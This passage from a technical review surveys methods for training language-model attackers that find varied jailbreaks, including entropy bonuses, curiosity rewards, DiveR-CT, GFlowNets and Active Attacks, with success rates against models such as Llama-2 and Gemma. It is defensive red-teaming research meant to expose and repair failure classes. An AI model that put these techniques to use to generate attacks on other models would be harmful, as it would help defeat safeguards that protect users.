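weight = 0.01 + (*m* − 0.01) × (0.8 − *r*) / 0.8 when *r* is below 0.8, and 0.01 otherwise

Here *m* is the maximum weight. With *m* = 0.1 and an average reward of 0.4, the weight is 0.055. The bonus therefore encourages more exploration when the attacker's average reward is low. It applies only while average entropy is below 2 nats, and only to the first five tokens, which tend to set an attack's strategy.

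The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. It has no bonus. Instead, it estimates whether training on each token will raise or lower entropy. If the increases add up to *U* and the decreases to *D*, it calculates

λ = (*D* − *U*) / (*D* + *U*)

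and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. If *D* is 60 and *U* is 40, λ is 0.2, and both totals become 48, so the estimated net change is zero.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three 14-billion-parameter attackers for 200 steps each against GPT-4.1, changing only the entropy method. Each then wrote eight attacks per test request:

| Measure | No remedy | Adaptive bonus | OPEFO |
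|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (higher = more alike) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points. It was also hard to tune. With a maximum weight of 0.15 instead of 0.1, entropy rose sharply and the attacks became incoherent.

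With OPEFO, the attacker nearly always used the same framing as the attacker with no remedy, and varied only the phrasing. The attacker with the bonus used more settings and speakers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues considered these surface variations on a similar approach.

That judgement comes from reading samples rather than counting strategies, and each method was run only once. The rise in embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34 could still reflect a real spread across strategies, because by Song and colleagues' figures, even a switch from one shared strategy to all different ones would raise the distance by only about 0.07. However, the two studies' distances may not be comparable.

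The OPEFO result is weaker evidence against controlling token entropy than it appears, because OPEFO had little to correct. Its λ stayed within about 0.12 of zero, so the decreases in entropy never exceeded the increases by more than about 27%. Entropy in the OPEFO run started at 0.89 nats, while the attacker with no remedy ended at 1.02. If both started from the same level, entropy did not fall overall even without a remedy. Bullwinkel and colleagues also show entropy falling steadily in training without a bonus. That is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the fall was measured in a different run or over different tokens.

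The figures do show that strategies can collapse while word choice stays varied. An entropy of 1.02 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 2.8 tokens at every step. Someone monitoring only entropy would have had little reason to suspect that nearly all the attacks shared one framing.

### When a bonus does help

Yin and colleagues designed their bonus for a different problem, in which almost every attack fails. GRPO then reinforces the details of the few attacks that worked. The attacks become more alike, which makes another kind of success less likely, and learning stops before the attacker has found anything reliable.

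Their target was a model trained to resist prompt injection. They measured the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over 13 sets of tasks:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% |
| GRPO with extra weight on rare successes | 9% |
| GRPO with the entropy bonus | 57% |
| GRPO with both | 87% |

This large effect shows that an entropy bonus can help a search find its first reliable attack. The comparison measures success, not variety, so it doesn't show whether the attacker found many kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker already succeeded on 23% of requests before training, so it needed this kind of help much less.

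### Why training lowers entropy

Research on reasoning models explains why entropy often falls when training rewards only success. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* traces the change to a covariance. For a small update at one position in the text,

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π, Δ*z*)

where Δ*z* is the change in each token's logit. Suppose an attacker starts with one word 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. Raising the common word's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.022 nats. Raising the rare word's logit by the same amount increases it by about 0.022.

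Successful outputs consist mostly of tokens the model was already likely to write, so reinforcing them usually lowers entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. When Yu and colleagues checked the covariance formula between successive checkpoints, it predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 cases.

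Entropy can fall quickly. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO, its token entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker ended with about four times the maths model's starting entropy. One possible reason is that an attack can be worded in more ways than a calculation can.

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so the few words that set the strategy get the same reinforcement as the many that follow. Because the opening is so short, it can lose much of its variety while barely changing the average entropy across all tokens. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the first token's entropy fell steadily during training, while the outputs also became more alike in meaning and style. Tava's attackers fit this pattern, since most of their attacks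 came to start with the same four words.

The training method can also affect entropy. GRPO uses clipping to limit how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adjusting these limits can prevent entropy collapse in maths training. The adjustment also improved pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts.

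In Xu and colleagues' tests on a set of competition problems, adding a fixed entropy bonus to standard GRPO lowered pass@32 from 59.8% to 50.1%, and entropy grew out of control late in training. OPEFO reached 62.4%, but much of that gain came from making only one update per batch of answers, which raised GRPO to 61.3% without any entropy control.

### Does the signal have to be about strategies?

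Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that restoring real variety probably requires a signal defined over strategies, such as a reward for an approach that differs from earlier ones. They argue that GRPO reinforces whichever framing works reliably and does not push the attacker towards alternatives. However, they tested only methods that work on tokens. Two of these fell short, but that does not show that a strategy reward would do better.

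The strongest evidence against their view would be a method that keeps many strategies in use without information about them and without lowering the success rate. *DyJR* (2026) comes close to this in maths. During training, it stores recent correct solutions along with the probability the model gave each token when it wrote them. It then penalizes the model for moving away from those probabilities, so the model can still produce solutions that worked recently. The penalty doesn't identify or count strategies.

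To measure the effect, a language model sorted 16 solutions to each of 50 problems by their mathematical approach:

| Model | Problems with two or more approaches | Average approaches per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78% | 2.6 |
| After GRPO | 12% | 1.3 |
| After DyJR | 58% | 2.2 |

Average accuracy on six maths tests also rose, from 29.8% with GRPO to 34.1%. Training with a plain entropy bonus gave 29.7%, but the count of approaches didn't include a model trained that way.

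This result is evidence against the strict claim that a signal must be defined over strategies. It is weaker evidence against the reasoning behind that claim, because the stored solutions contain whole strategies that worked, even if nobody has labelled them. An entropy bonus protects any variety, including useless rewording, whereas DyJR protects alternatives that have succeeded. The count is also limited because it covers few problems, depends on a model's judgement and includes approaches that led to wrong answers.

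Other work on reasoning models has had mixed results. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, report that controlling entropy during training maintained diversity and produced better final models. In *LaDi-RL* (2026), only 18% to 22% of sampled solutions used distinct strategies when exploration worked token by token, compared with 40% and 52% when it varied whole solutions.

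*PrAg-PO* (2026) offers some support for using several sets of instructions. It varied the prompts during maths training and got more diverse reasoning without simply raising token entropy. For an attacker, this would mean varying its prompts, which requires neither an entropy bonus nor a way to recognize strategies.

A fair test on attackers would need to compare a run in which token entropy clearly falls with one that holds it steady. Someone who doesn't know which run each attack came from would count the strategies among the successful attacks. If, across several pairs of runs, holding entropy steady preserved most of the strategies at the same success rate, Bullwinkel and colleagues' conclusion would be wrong. If a reward for new strategies failed to preserve them, that would also count against the conclusion.

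## Do curiosity and novelty rewards restore exploration?

A novelty reward gives an attacker credit for writing something unlike what came before. In tests on language models, such rewards have made attacks far more varied, sometimes with almost no drop in success rate. But the rewards depend on the distance between texts, which an attacker can increase by changing the subject while exploiting the same weakness. The clearest case of a novelty reward leading to new kinds of failure comes from simulated driving.

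### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Curiosity rewards come from research on agents that learn to explore mazes and video games, where the real reward can be so rare that an agent seldom finds it. A curious agent also earns reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. The agent predicts what will follow each action, and its prediction error is this extra reward. Once the agent can predict what happens in a corridor, it no longer earns the extra reward there, so it moves on.

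Curiosity rewards based on prediction error fail when part of the environment is random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that even a perfect predictor receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the next outcome. If pressing a button switches a television to one of eight channels at random, each press earns an average of 3 bits, however long the agent has been watching. Experiments with an agent that could change the channel on such a TV in a maze confirmed that the randomness could be a problem. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

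The harm a curiosity reward does depends on its weight. In a small worked example in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), an agent with a curiosity weight of 4 or more reliably learned to watch TV instead of collecting the real reward. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), compared with an agent that learned by pursuing a goal, an agent with a novelty reward spent two to four times as long in the TV room, even after it had found the goal.

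Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error over time, since noise never becomes more predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) takes the same approach. In its test with random images, the reward for noise faded after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for an earlier noise-resistant method. Another remedy ignores anything the agent can't affect, but it fails if the agent can control the source of the noise, such as a TV with a remote control.

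An attacker can produce novelty at will, because it writes the text that the novelty reward scores. For example, there are 10²⁰ ways to add five random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 to the end of an attack. Nearly all of them would be new, but none would provide information about the target. A penalty on gibberish prevents this, but the attacker can still earn the reward by fluently changing the subject without changing why the attack works.

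### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to attackers. They argued that neither a success reward nor a KL penalty gives an attacker any reason to try something it hasn't tried before. An entropy bonus makes it more random, but it can satisfy the bonus by cycling through a fixed set of old attacks. So they added rewards that depend on the history of the search:

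reward = *R*(*y*) − β log(π(*x*)/π_ref(*x*)) − λ log π(*x*) + *w*₁*B*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*B*₂(*x*)

Here *x* is the attack, *y* is the target's reply, and *R*(*y*) is a classifier's probability that the reply is toxic. The next two terms are the KL penalty, with β = 0.001, and the entropy bonus, with λ = 0.01. The last two are the novelty rewards, each with a weight of 1:

- *B*₁ is minus the attack's Self-BLEU score (word overlap) against earlier attacks.
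- *B*₂ is minus the cosine similarity between the attack's embedding and those of all earlier attacks.

For example, suppose an attack gets a toxic reply with probability 0.95 but has a word overlap of 0.9 and an embedding similarity of 0.6 with earlier attacks. Its reward is 0.95 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.55, ignoring the two small terms. A newer attack with a toxicity of 0.6, an overlap of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.1. The attacker therefore earns more from a new, less reliable attack than from repeating a reliable one. But an attack that fails completely, with the same low overlap and similarity, earns −0.5, still slightly more than the repeated success. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to tune the weights to stop novelty from dominating.

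Hong and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. In one task it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and a GPT-2 model trained on such reviews continued the text. In another it wrote instructions for two models trained to follow them, GPT2-alpaca and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly-v2-7B. In the instruction task, every reinforcement-learning method also penalized gibberish. They ran each method three times.

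On film reviews, the curious attacker succeeded about as often as one trained without novelty rewards, and its successful attacks were much more varied in wording and embeddings. On instructions, it also succeeded more often than the other attacker. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped there because effective attacks were harder to find. They also tested a reward based on Casper and colleagues' diversity term, but applied it to the target's replies instead. An attacker trained with this reward got varied replies by asking much the same thing repeatedly.

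Simpler remedies worked less well on the film-review task. No setting of the KL penalty weight matched the curious attacker on both success and variety, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 still produced much less variety than the curious attacker did. An entropy bonus alone slightly increased the spread of embeddings but left word overlap unchanged. Adding the word-overlap reward improved both measures, and combining all the rewards gave the most variety.

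### Incomplete sentences and a doubtful classifier

Hong and colleagues noticed that the curious attacker sometimes exploited Dolly by writing incomplete sentences. Dolly had learned to follow instructions but still tended to continue whatever text it received, so a suggestive fragment could lead it to write a toxic continuation.

The paper includes nine prompts from each attacker. Eight of the nine from the attacker without a diversity reward follow one template. The curiosity-driven attacker's nine all differ, but several break off mid-sentence and at least five are about sex. These are selected examples, so the proportions mean little, but they show how a search can score well on novelty while much of its success comes from one tendency of the target, such as completing fragments. If retraining Dolly to stop doing this blocked all the attacks that rely on it, those attacks would form a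 single failure class, whatever their topics.

The paper's best-known result has a different weakness. Hong and colleagues used the same small attacker against LLaMA2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies and which gave none on an existing test. The attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier counted as toxic. Sixteen people, with five minutes each and 100 attempts in total, found no prompts whose replies scored above 50%.

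Some of the printed replies don't look toxic. The classifier gave a 94% chance of toxicity to a reply that becoming a doctor isn't realistic for a language model, and 51% to one that college football isn't a real activity. A third reply, that a Chinese cook has no personal life, is at least demeaning. LLaMA2's instructions were to explain when a question made no sense, and these replies look like clumsy attempts to do so. The attacker may have found a real weakness in how LLaMA2 handles odd questions, but some of the 196 successes are probably classifier errors.

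### DiveR-CT: success as a threshold

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, changed two parts of this design. They stopped maximizing the toxicity score and instead required its average to reach a threshold, such as 0.7. The attacker maximizes novelty subject to that condition. In training, this means adding

λ × (average toxicity − threshold)

to the objective, where λ is a weight that adjusts itself. It rises while the average is below the threshold and falls once the average is above it.

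A threshold leaves more room for variety because extra toxicity then adds little to the reward. Suppose one attack scores 0.96 for toxicity and has a similarity of 0.5 to earlier attacks, and another scores 0.83 with a similarity of 0.4. With λ, the weight on toxicity, fixed at 1, the more toxic attack gets the higher reward, 0.46 against 0.43. If λ has fallen to 0.2, the more novel one does, with −0.23 against −0.31. Zhao and colleagues argue that little is lost, because the toxicity score reflects the classifier's confidence, and a person might well find the lower-scoring reply more harmful.

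In practice, λ and the average toxicity rose and fell in waves. Zhao and colleagues suspect that each wave works as a small reset, in which the attacker drifts away from what succeeds and the novelty reward pushes it towards a different topic when it has to find success again. They didn't test this explanation.

### Nearest neighbours instead of the whole history

Zhao and colleagues also compared each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Hong and colleagues' embedding reward instead uses the average similarity to every earlier attack, so each new attack affects the average less as the history grows. With *t* earlier attacks, repeating the latest one changes its average similarity by at most 2/(*t* + 1).

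Suppose the history holds 100,000 attacks and the attacker finds an outlier with an average similarity of 0.10 to them. After 1,000 exact copies, the average has only risen to

(100,000 × 0.10 + 1,000 × 1) / 101,000 ≈ 0.109

so the outlier still earns nearly its full novelty reward. With 16 nearest neighbours, 16 copies are enough to raise the similarity to 1 and remove the reward. Hong and colleagues' word-overlap term would catch exact copies, but perhaps not paraphrases of the same outlier. This is almost the reverse of the noisy TV problem, since the agent keeps earning a novelty reward for something that is no longer new.

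### What the two changes achieved

Zhao and colleagues used a GPT-2 model trained on instructions as both attacker and target, with 512,000 attacks per run and three runs per setting. Since variety tends to fall as success rises, they compared attackers with similar success rates. The Vendi score, one of their measures, estimates how many truly distinct items a sample contains. Their scores are below 1, so they probably reported it as a share of the 1,000 attacks sampled, and the last column is based on that reading.

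| Attacker | Attack success rate | Word variety (1 − Self-BLEU) | Mean embedding distance | Distinct attacks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No novelty reward | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Curiosity, success weight 1 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 76 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 110 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 84 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 123 |
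| Curiosity, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 83 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 128 |

Adding Hong and colleagues' novelty reward produced the largest gain in diversity and lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. DiveR-CT then increased the number of distinct attacks by about 45% at the two higher success levels. Its gain in mean embedding distance was much smaller, and at the highest success level could easily be due to chance.

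Most of DiveR-CT's gain seems to come from the threshold. At a success rate of about 69%, the curious attacker wrote 84 distinct attacks per 1,000. DiveR-CT wrote 117 when it compared attacks with the whole history and 123 when it compared them with 16 neighbours. The difference between the two DiveR-CT results is within the margin of error.

The threshold also made the success rate easier to control. Lowering the curious attacker's success weight from 0.4 to 0.3 cut its success rate by 25 points, whereas DiveR-CT's success rate stayed close to whatever threshold Zhao and colleagues chose. The difference mattered more against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are harder to attack. Against these models, the curious attacker's success rate dropped sharply with its default weights. That fits the arithmetic above, because when success is rare, the attacker can earn reward most easily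 by being different.

Zhao and colleagues retrained the target model to refuse attacks from each method, then tested it on three existing collections of attacks. Training on the curious attacker's output gave better protection than training on the output of the attacker without novelty rewards, and training on DiveR-CT's output gave the best. Of these text experiments, this one comes closest to testing for separate failure classes, because it measures how well a repair based on one set of attacks stops others. However, the target was a small, weak model, and examples on more topics may simply have taught it to refuse more broadly.

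With a newer safety classifier that recognizes more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT also produced attacks related to cybersecurity, which the other attackers did not. The earlier classifier scored only toxic language. A novelty reward can lead an attacker to a new kind of harmful attack, but the attacker has little incentive to keep producing attacks of that kind unless the classifier scores them as harmful.

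### Two results from 2026

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an NVIDIA study from April 2026, tested a novelty reward on a newer attacker, Qwen3-8B. The attacker's instructions describe a goal in plain language, with a specific example and a suggested disguise, which supplies a lot of variety before training. Trained without a diversity term, the study's best attacker on familiar goals succeeded 85% of the time, up from 34% before training, but its success rate on goals held out of training rose only from 21% to 29%.

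The NVIDIA researchers then added a reward for attacks with low similarity to a fixed set that Qwen3-8B had written before training. With Qwen3-8B as the target and one pass through the training data, attacks succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals and more often on unfamiliar ones. The successful attacks were also more varied than the untrained model's. The training collapse described earlier occurred with Gemma-3-12b as the target and three passes through the data.

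Because the reference set never grows, an attacker could move to one spot far from where it began, stay there, and keep earning the full reward, although this didn't happen in the run that worked. The balance of rewards may also have been a problem. The appendix gives a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack in both configurations, so lowering the similarity by 0.2 would earn as much as succeeding. This can't be the whole explanation, since one of the two runs trained well, and the main text gives a success reward of 1.0 for the best configuration.

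Each result comes from a single run, so both the collapse and the gain on unfamiliar goals could be due to chance. When the researchers read attacks written with the diversity term, they couldn't identify any features that attacks written without it lacked, though they had expected more creative attacks.

In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the trade-off by separating exploration from exploitation. They first trained an attacker only for novelty and used another model to paraphrase its best prompts. They then trained the attacker for toxicity, with a smaller reward for novelty and a KL penalty that loosened over time. The toxicity reward used the most toxic of several replies to each prompt, which favoured attacks that occasionally work very well.

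Against Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they report:

| Method | Self-BLEU (higher = more alike) | Unique two-word sequences | Toxicity of replies (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 0.47 | 34% | 0.16 |
| CALM, which rewards novelty word by word | 0.23 | 44% | 0.61 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.03 | 95% | 0.65 |

ToxiPrompt scores best in every column, so greater variety doesn't have to mean weaker attacks. But both measures of variety count only shared words, and paraphrasing is designed to change words while keeping the meaning. An attacker with one idea and a good paraphraser could score very well on both. The novelty reward also compares a prompt only with others in the same batch, so it doesn't stop the attacker from returning to an idea from an earlier batch. The curious attacker's low toxicity is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that its default weights suit easy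 targets.

### Accidents in simulated traffic

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures in vehicles. It began with aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. In a simulator, the search controls conditions such as pedestrian movement and sensor noise. Its reward is highest when it causes a collision through events that are individually likely, so it tends to keep returning to the most likely accident.

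Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, added a reward for accidents that unfold differently from those already found. To compare two paths, they cut each into *n* segments, take the centre *c*ᵢ of each segment, and average the distances between matching centres:

*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ ‖*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ′‖

A new accident earns reward in proportion to its average *D* from earlier ones. They tested this with two cars approaching a crossing and two pedestrians trying to cross. A failure meant that the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the car behind. Both versions of the search ran for the same number of iterations and returned 25 failures:

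| Type of failure | Original reward | With the dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian walks into the stopped lead car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

The original search had collapsed onto an accident the car could do nothing about. With the new reward, the search found two other accidents, which look like separate failure classes, since better braking for pedestrians wouldn't stop the second car from following too closely. This is only one comparison in a simple simulator, but it counts kinds of failure directly, which none of the text studies do.

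The reward probably worked well because a vehicle's path is closely tied to the cause of the accident. For example, a car that is tailgating moves differently from one that has stopped for a pedestrian. Two attacks on a language model, however, can use very different words and still succeed for the same reason.

Even so, 15 of the 25 failures were unavoidable. An accident can be different from earlier ones and still not be worth finding. Corso and colleagues addressed this with a separate reward, which counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of safe-driving rules for long enough beforehand. They left combining the two rewards to future work.

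### What the studies measured as variety

Most of these studies trained the attacker on a measure of variety and then used much the same measure to judge the result.

| Study | What the novelty reward paid for | How the study measured variety |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Low word overlap with earlier attacks, and distance from their embeddings | Word overlap and embedding distance among successful attacks |
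| Zhao and colleagues | The same, but with distance from the 16 nearest embeddings | The same, plus Vendi scores based on word sequences and embeddings |
| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* | Embedding distance from a fixed set of attacks | Embedding distance between successful attacks |
| Lee and Lee | Low word overlap, varied vocabulary and embedding distance within a batch | Word overlap and unique two-word sequences |
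| Corso and colleagues | Distance between paths | Types of accident |

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (*RedRFT*, 2025) criticize earlier work on trained attackers for evaluating them with the same rewards used in training and for counting gibberish as variety. They reran five methods on shared code, with GPT-2 as both attacker and target, and filtered out gibberish. DiveR-CT again did better than curiosity-driven red teaming, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on the original code or scoring. They also trained an attacker on a new diversity score and reported that it beat both methods by a wide margin, but the measure they used for this comparison was built from the same score.

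Embedding distance is a poor measure of differences in strategy when the attacker can choose its own topics, as it could in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Based on Song and colleagues' figures, an attacker gets about five times as much credit for novelty when it applies an old strategy to a new topic as when it finds a new strategy, unless the measure removes the topic first.

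## Does it help to change the training objective or the target?

Training attackers to sample many good attacks instead of only the best one has kept their attacks more varied. Repeatedly repairing the target and starting again with a fresh attacker has also helped. Training the attacker and target at the same time is less dependable, because attacks stayed varied in one study but narrowed in others.

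### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack has three times the reward of another, the attacker should write it three times as often, whereas ordinary training would favour it more and more. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained attackers this way with the reward

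R(*x*) = exp(average of log *t* / β) × π_ref(*x*)^(1/γ)

Here *t* is a classifier's probability that the target's reply to attack *x* is toxic, averaged over several replies. The second factor favours natural-sounding text, and β and γ set how much each factor counts. For each attack, training minimizes

loss = (log Z + log π(*x*) − log R(*x*))²

where Z is a learned number that should end up equal to the sum of all rewards. Suppose that only two attacks exist, with rewards of 3 and 1. The loss is zero for both only when Z is 4 and the attacker writes them 75% and 25% of the time.

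The loss also works on attacks the current attacker didn't write. Lee and colleagues took about half of their training examples from a store of earlier attacks, so training could still reinforce attacks that the attacker had almost stopped writing.

The objective doesn't guarantee variety, though. If γ is 1, the ideal attacker has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, so a small β still concentrates it on the highest-scoring attacks. Suppose two equally natural attacks have toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.5. With β = 1, the ideal attacker produces the first 1.8 times as often as the second, but with β = 0.1 that ratio rises to 1.8¹⁰, or about 360.

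The factor for natural text can distort the search even more. Lee and colleagues print three attacks with almost the same toxicity score, but the log of this factor is about −26 for the shortest and −83 and −88 for the others. By the formula, the attacker should write the shortest at least 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others.

They therefore added a second stage. They collected the first-stage attacks that passed a threshold on both factors, went back to the original attacker, and trained it to imitate them, weighting every attack equally. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second took about two.

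The next table shows attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and how well their attacks transferred to ten other models:

| Attacker | Success against Gemma-2b-it | Success against the ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward and KL penalty | 98% | 0% on nine models, 91% on one |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% on all ten |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 4% to 44% |
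| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 23% to 77% |

The attacker with the highest success rate produced almost the same prompt every time. The two-stage attacker succeeded less often on Gemma-2b-it but found attacks that worked on every model. In a separate run against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it succeeded 81% of the time with a mean embedding distance of 0.83 between attacks.

The curious attacker's complete failure is surprising, because Hong and colleagues' original version had some apparent successes against Llama-2-7b-chat. Lee and colleagues' version again found none against that model. The two teams used different classifiers, and Lee and colleagues' version may also have had unsuitable reward weights. Their version is therefore a weak baseline for judging how much better GFlowNets are than novelty rewards.

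Lee and colleagues also retrained a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse the attacks found by each of six methods. Between 81% and 92% of the two-stage attacker's attacks still worked on the copies retrained against other methods, compared with 4% on the copy retrained against the two-stage attacker itself. The other methods had evidently missed much of what the two-stage attacker found, though several of them had found almost nothing.

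### Raising the reward of rare successes

GX-Chen and colleagues' correction, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), targets the advantage that common outputs inherit from the reference model. MARA chooses an anchor, a successful output that the reference model writes often. It then gives every other successful output *x* the reward

new *r*(*x*) = *r*(anchor) + β × log(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(*x*))

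Putting this into the odds formula for the best policy makes *x* and the anchor equally likely. Suppose two attacks always succeed and the reference model writes one 100 times as often as the other. With β = 0.005, Tava's setting, raising the rarer attack's reward from 1 to only 1.023 makes the two equally likely.

For successful outputs, the correction cancels the part of the KL penalty that favours outputs that are likely under the reference model. What remains acts as an entropy bonus that applies only to successes, so MARA doesn't reward useless variety among failures. But like an ordinary entropy bonus, it favours strategies that can be worded in more ways.

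MARA might also act too slowly to help an attacker. It changes which policy is best, but Tava's attackers narrowed long before they came close to their own best policy. In a GRPO group where half of the attacks fail, an extra reward of 0.023 raises an attack's advantage by only about 0.05.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report more varied outputs with no loss of quality, but they didn't test it on attackers.

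### Dividing the reward by how common an outcome is

Sinha and colleagues' correction changes the size of each update directly. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by its share of the group:

new *r* = *r* / max(share of the group with this outcome, ε)

The limit ε stops very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. Without the limit, and with exact probabilities instead of estimates from a group, the odds between outcomes *i* and *j* follow

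rate of change of log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) − (*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ) × (sum of all rewards)

If two strategies always succeed and make up 80% and 20% of attacks, the rate is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. The more common one's share falls until each makes up half of attacks. If they instead succeed 60% and 50% of the time, they settle at about 55% and 45% of attacks, in proportion to their rewards.

The effect on GRPO is easiest to see in a single group of 16 attacks. These figures use ε = 0.2:

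| Group | Method | Advantage of a common success | Advantage of the rare success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 common successes, 1 rare success, 8 failures | Ordinary GRPO | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 common successes, 1 rare success, 8 failures | With scaling | +0.67 | +2.5 | −0.90 |
| 15 common successes, 1 rare success | Ordinary GRPO | 0 | 0 | (none) |
| 15 common successes, 1 rare success | With scaling | −0.26 | +3.9 | (none) |

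With scaling, even the second group, which has no effect in ordinary GRPO, strongly reinforces the rare strategy. A strategy that doesn't appear in the group still gets no reinforcement.

Sinha and colleagues tried scaling on their grid with two equally good destinations, and the agent kept visiting both about equally often. It still used only a few of the possible routes to each. The equivalent for an attacker would be keeping several strategies but few wordings of each.

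They also trained language models on HypoSpace, a set of problems with a known, finite list of valid answers. The score is the share of those answers that a model finds:

| Type of problem | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 10% | 11% | 61% |

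FlowRL adapts the GFlowNet idea of producing outputs in proportion to their reward to reinforcement learning, but this didn't preserve variety here. The gains from scaling are large, and each figure is an average of five runs, but the 44% for causal graphs was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and ε, whose scores ranged from 18% to 44%. With ε = 0.2, doubling the group size from 16 to 32 lowered the score to 26%.

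On one molecule-design task, scaling raised the number of distinct molecules that passed a demanding quality threshold from 418 to 1,580. Sinha and colleagues didn't test the method on attackers either.

Applying it to an attacker would require deciding which attacks count as the same outcome. If only identical texts count as the same, nearly every attack in a group of 16 is unique, so scaling multiplies the reward for every success by the same number, and GRPO's normalization cancels the change. If attacks with the same strategy count as the same, a classifier has to label every attack, and the attacker could earn extra reward by writing attacks that the classifier mislabels.

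### Repairing the target during the search

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, kept the GFlowNet objective but changed the target during the search. Their method repeats three steps, five times by default:

1. Train the attacker against the current target and save the attacks that work.
2. Retrain the target to refuse all the attacks saved so far.
3. Reset the attacker to its original state and empty its store of past attacks.

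At the end, a fresh attacker learns to imitate the attacks from every round.

Step 2 removes the reward for the saved attacks and for any others that the same repair stops. This is close to rewarding the attacker once per failure class, but not identical, because training a model to refuse some attacks may block unrelated requests or miss close variants.

Yun and colleagues compared this attacker with an ordinary GFlowNet attacker that made the same number of reward queries. They retrained copies of the target against 1,024 attacks from each, then tried each attacker's attacks on the copy retrained against the other's. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs:

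| Target | Active Attacks on the copy repaired with GFlowNet attacks | GFlowNet attacks on the copy repaired with Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 31.3% ± 25.5 | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.8% ± 7.2 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 26.2% ± 37.0 | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.3% ± 19.4 | 0.26% |

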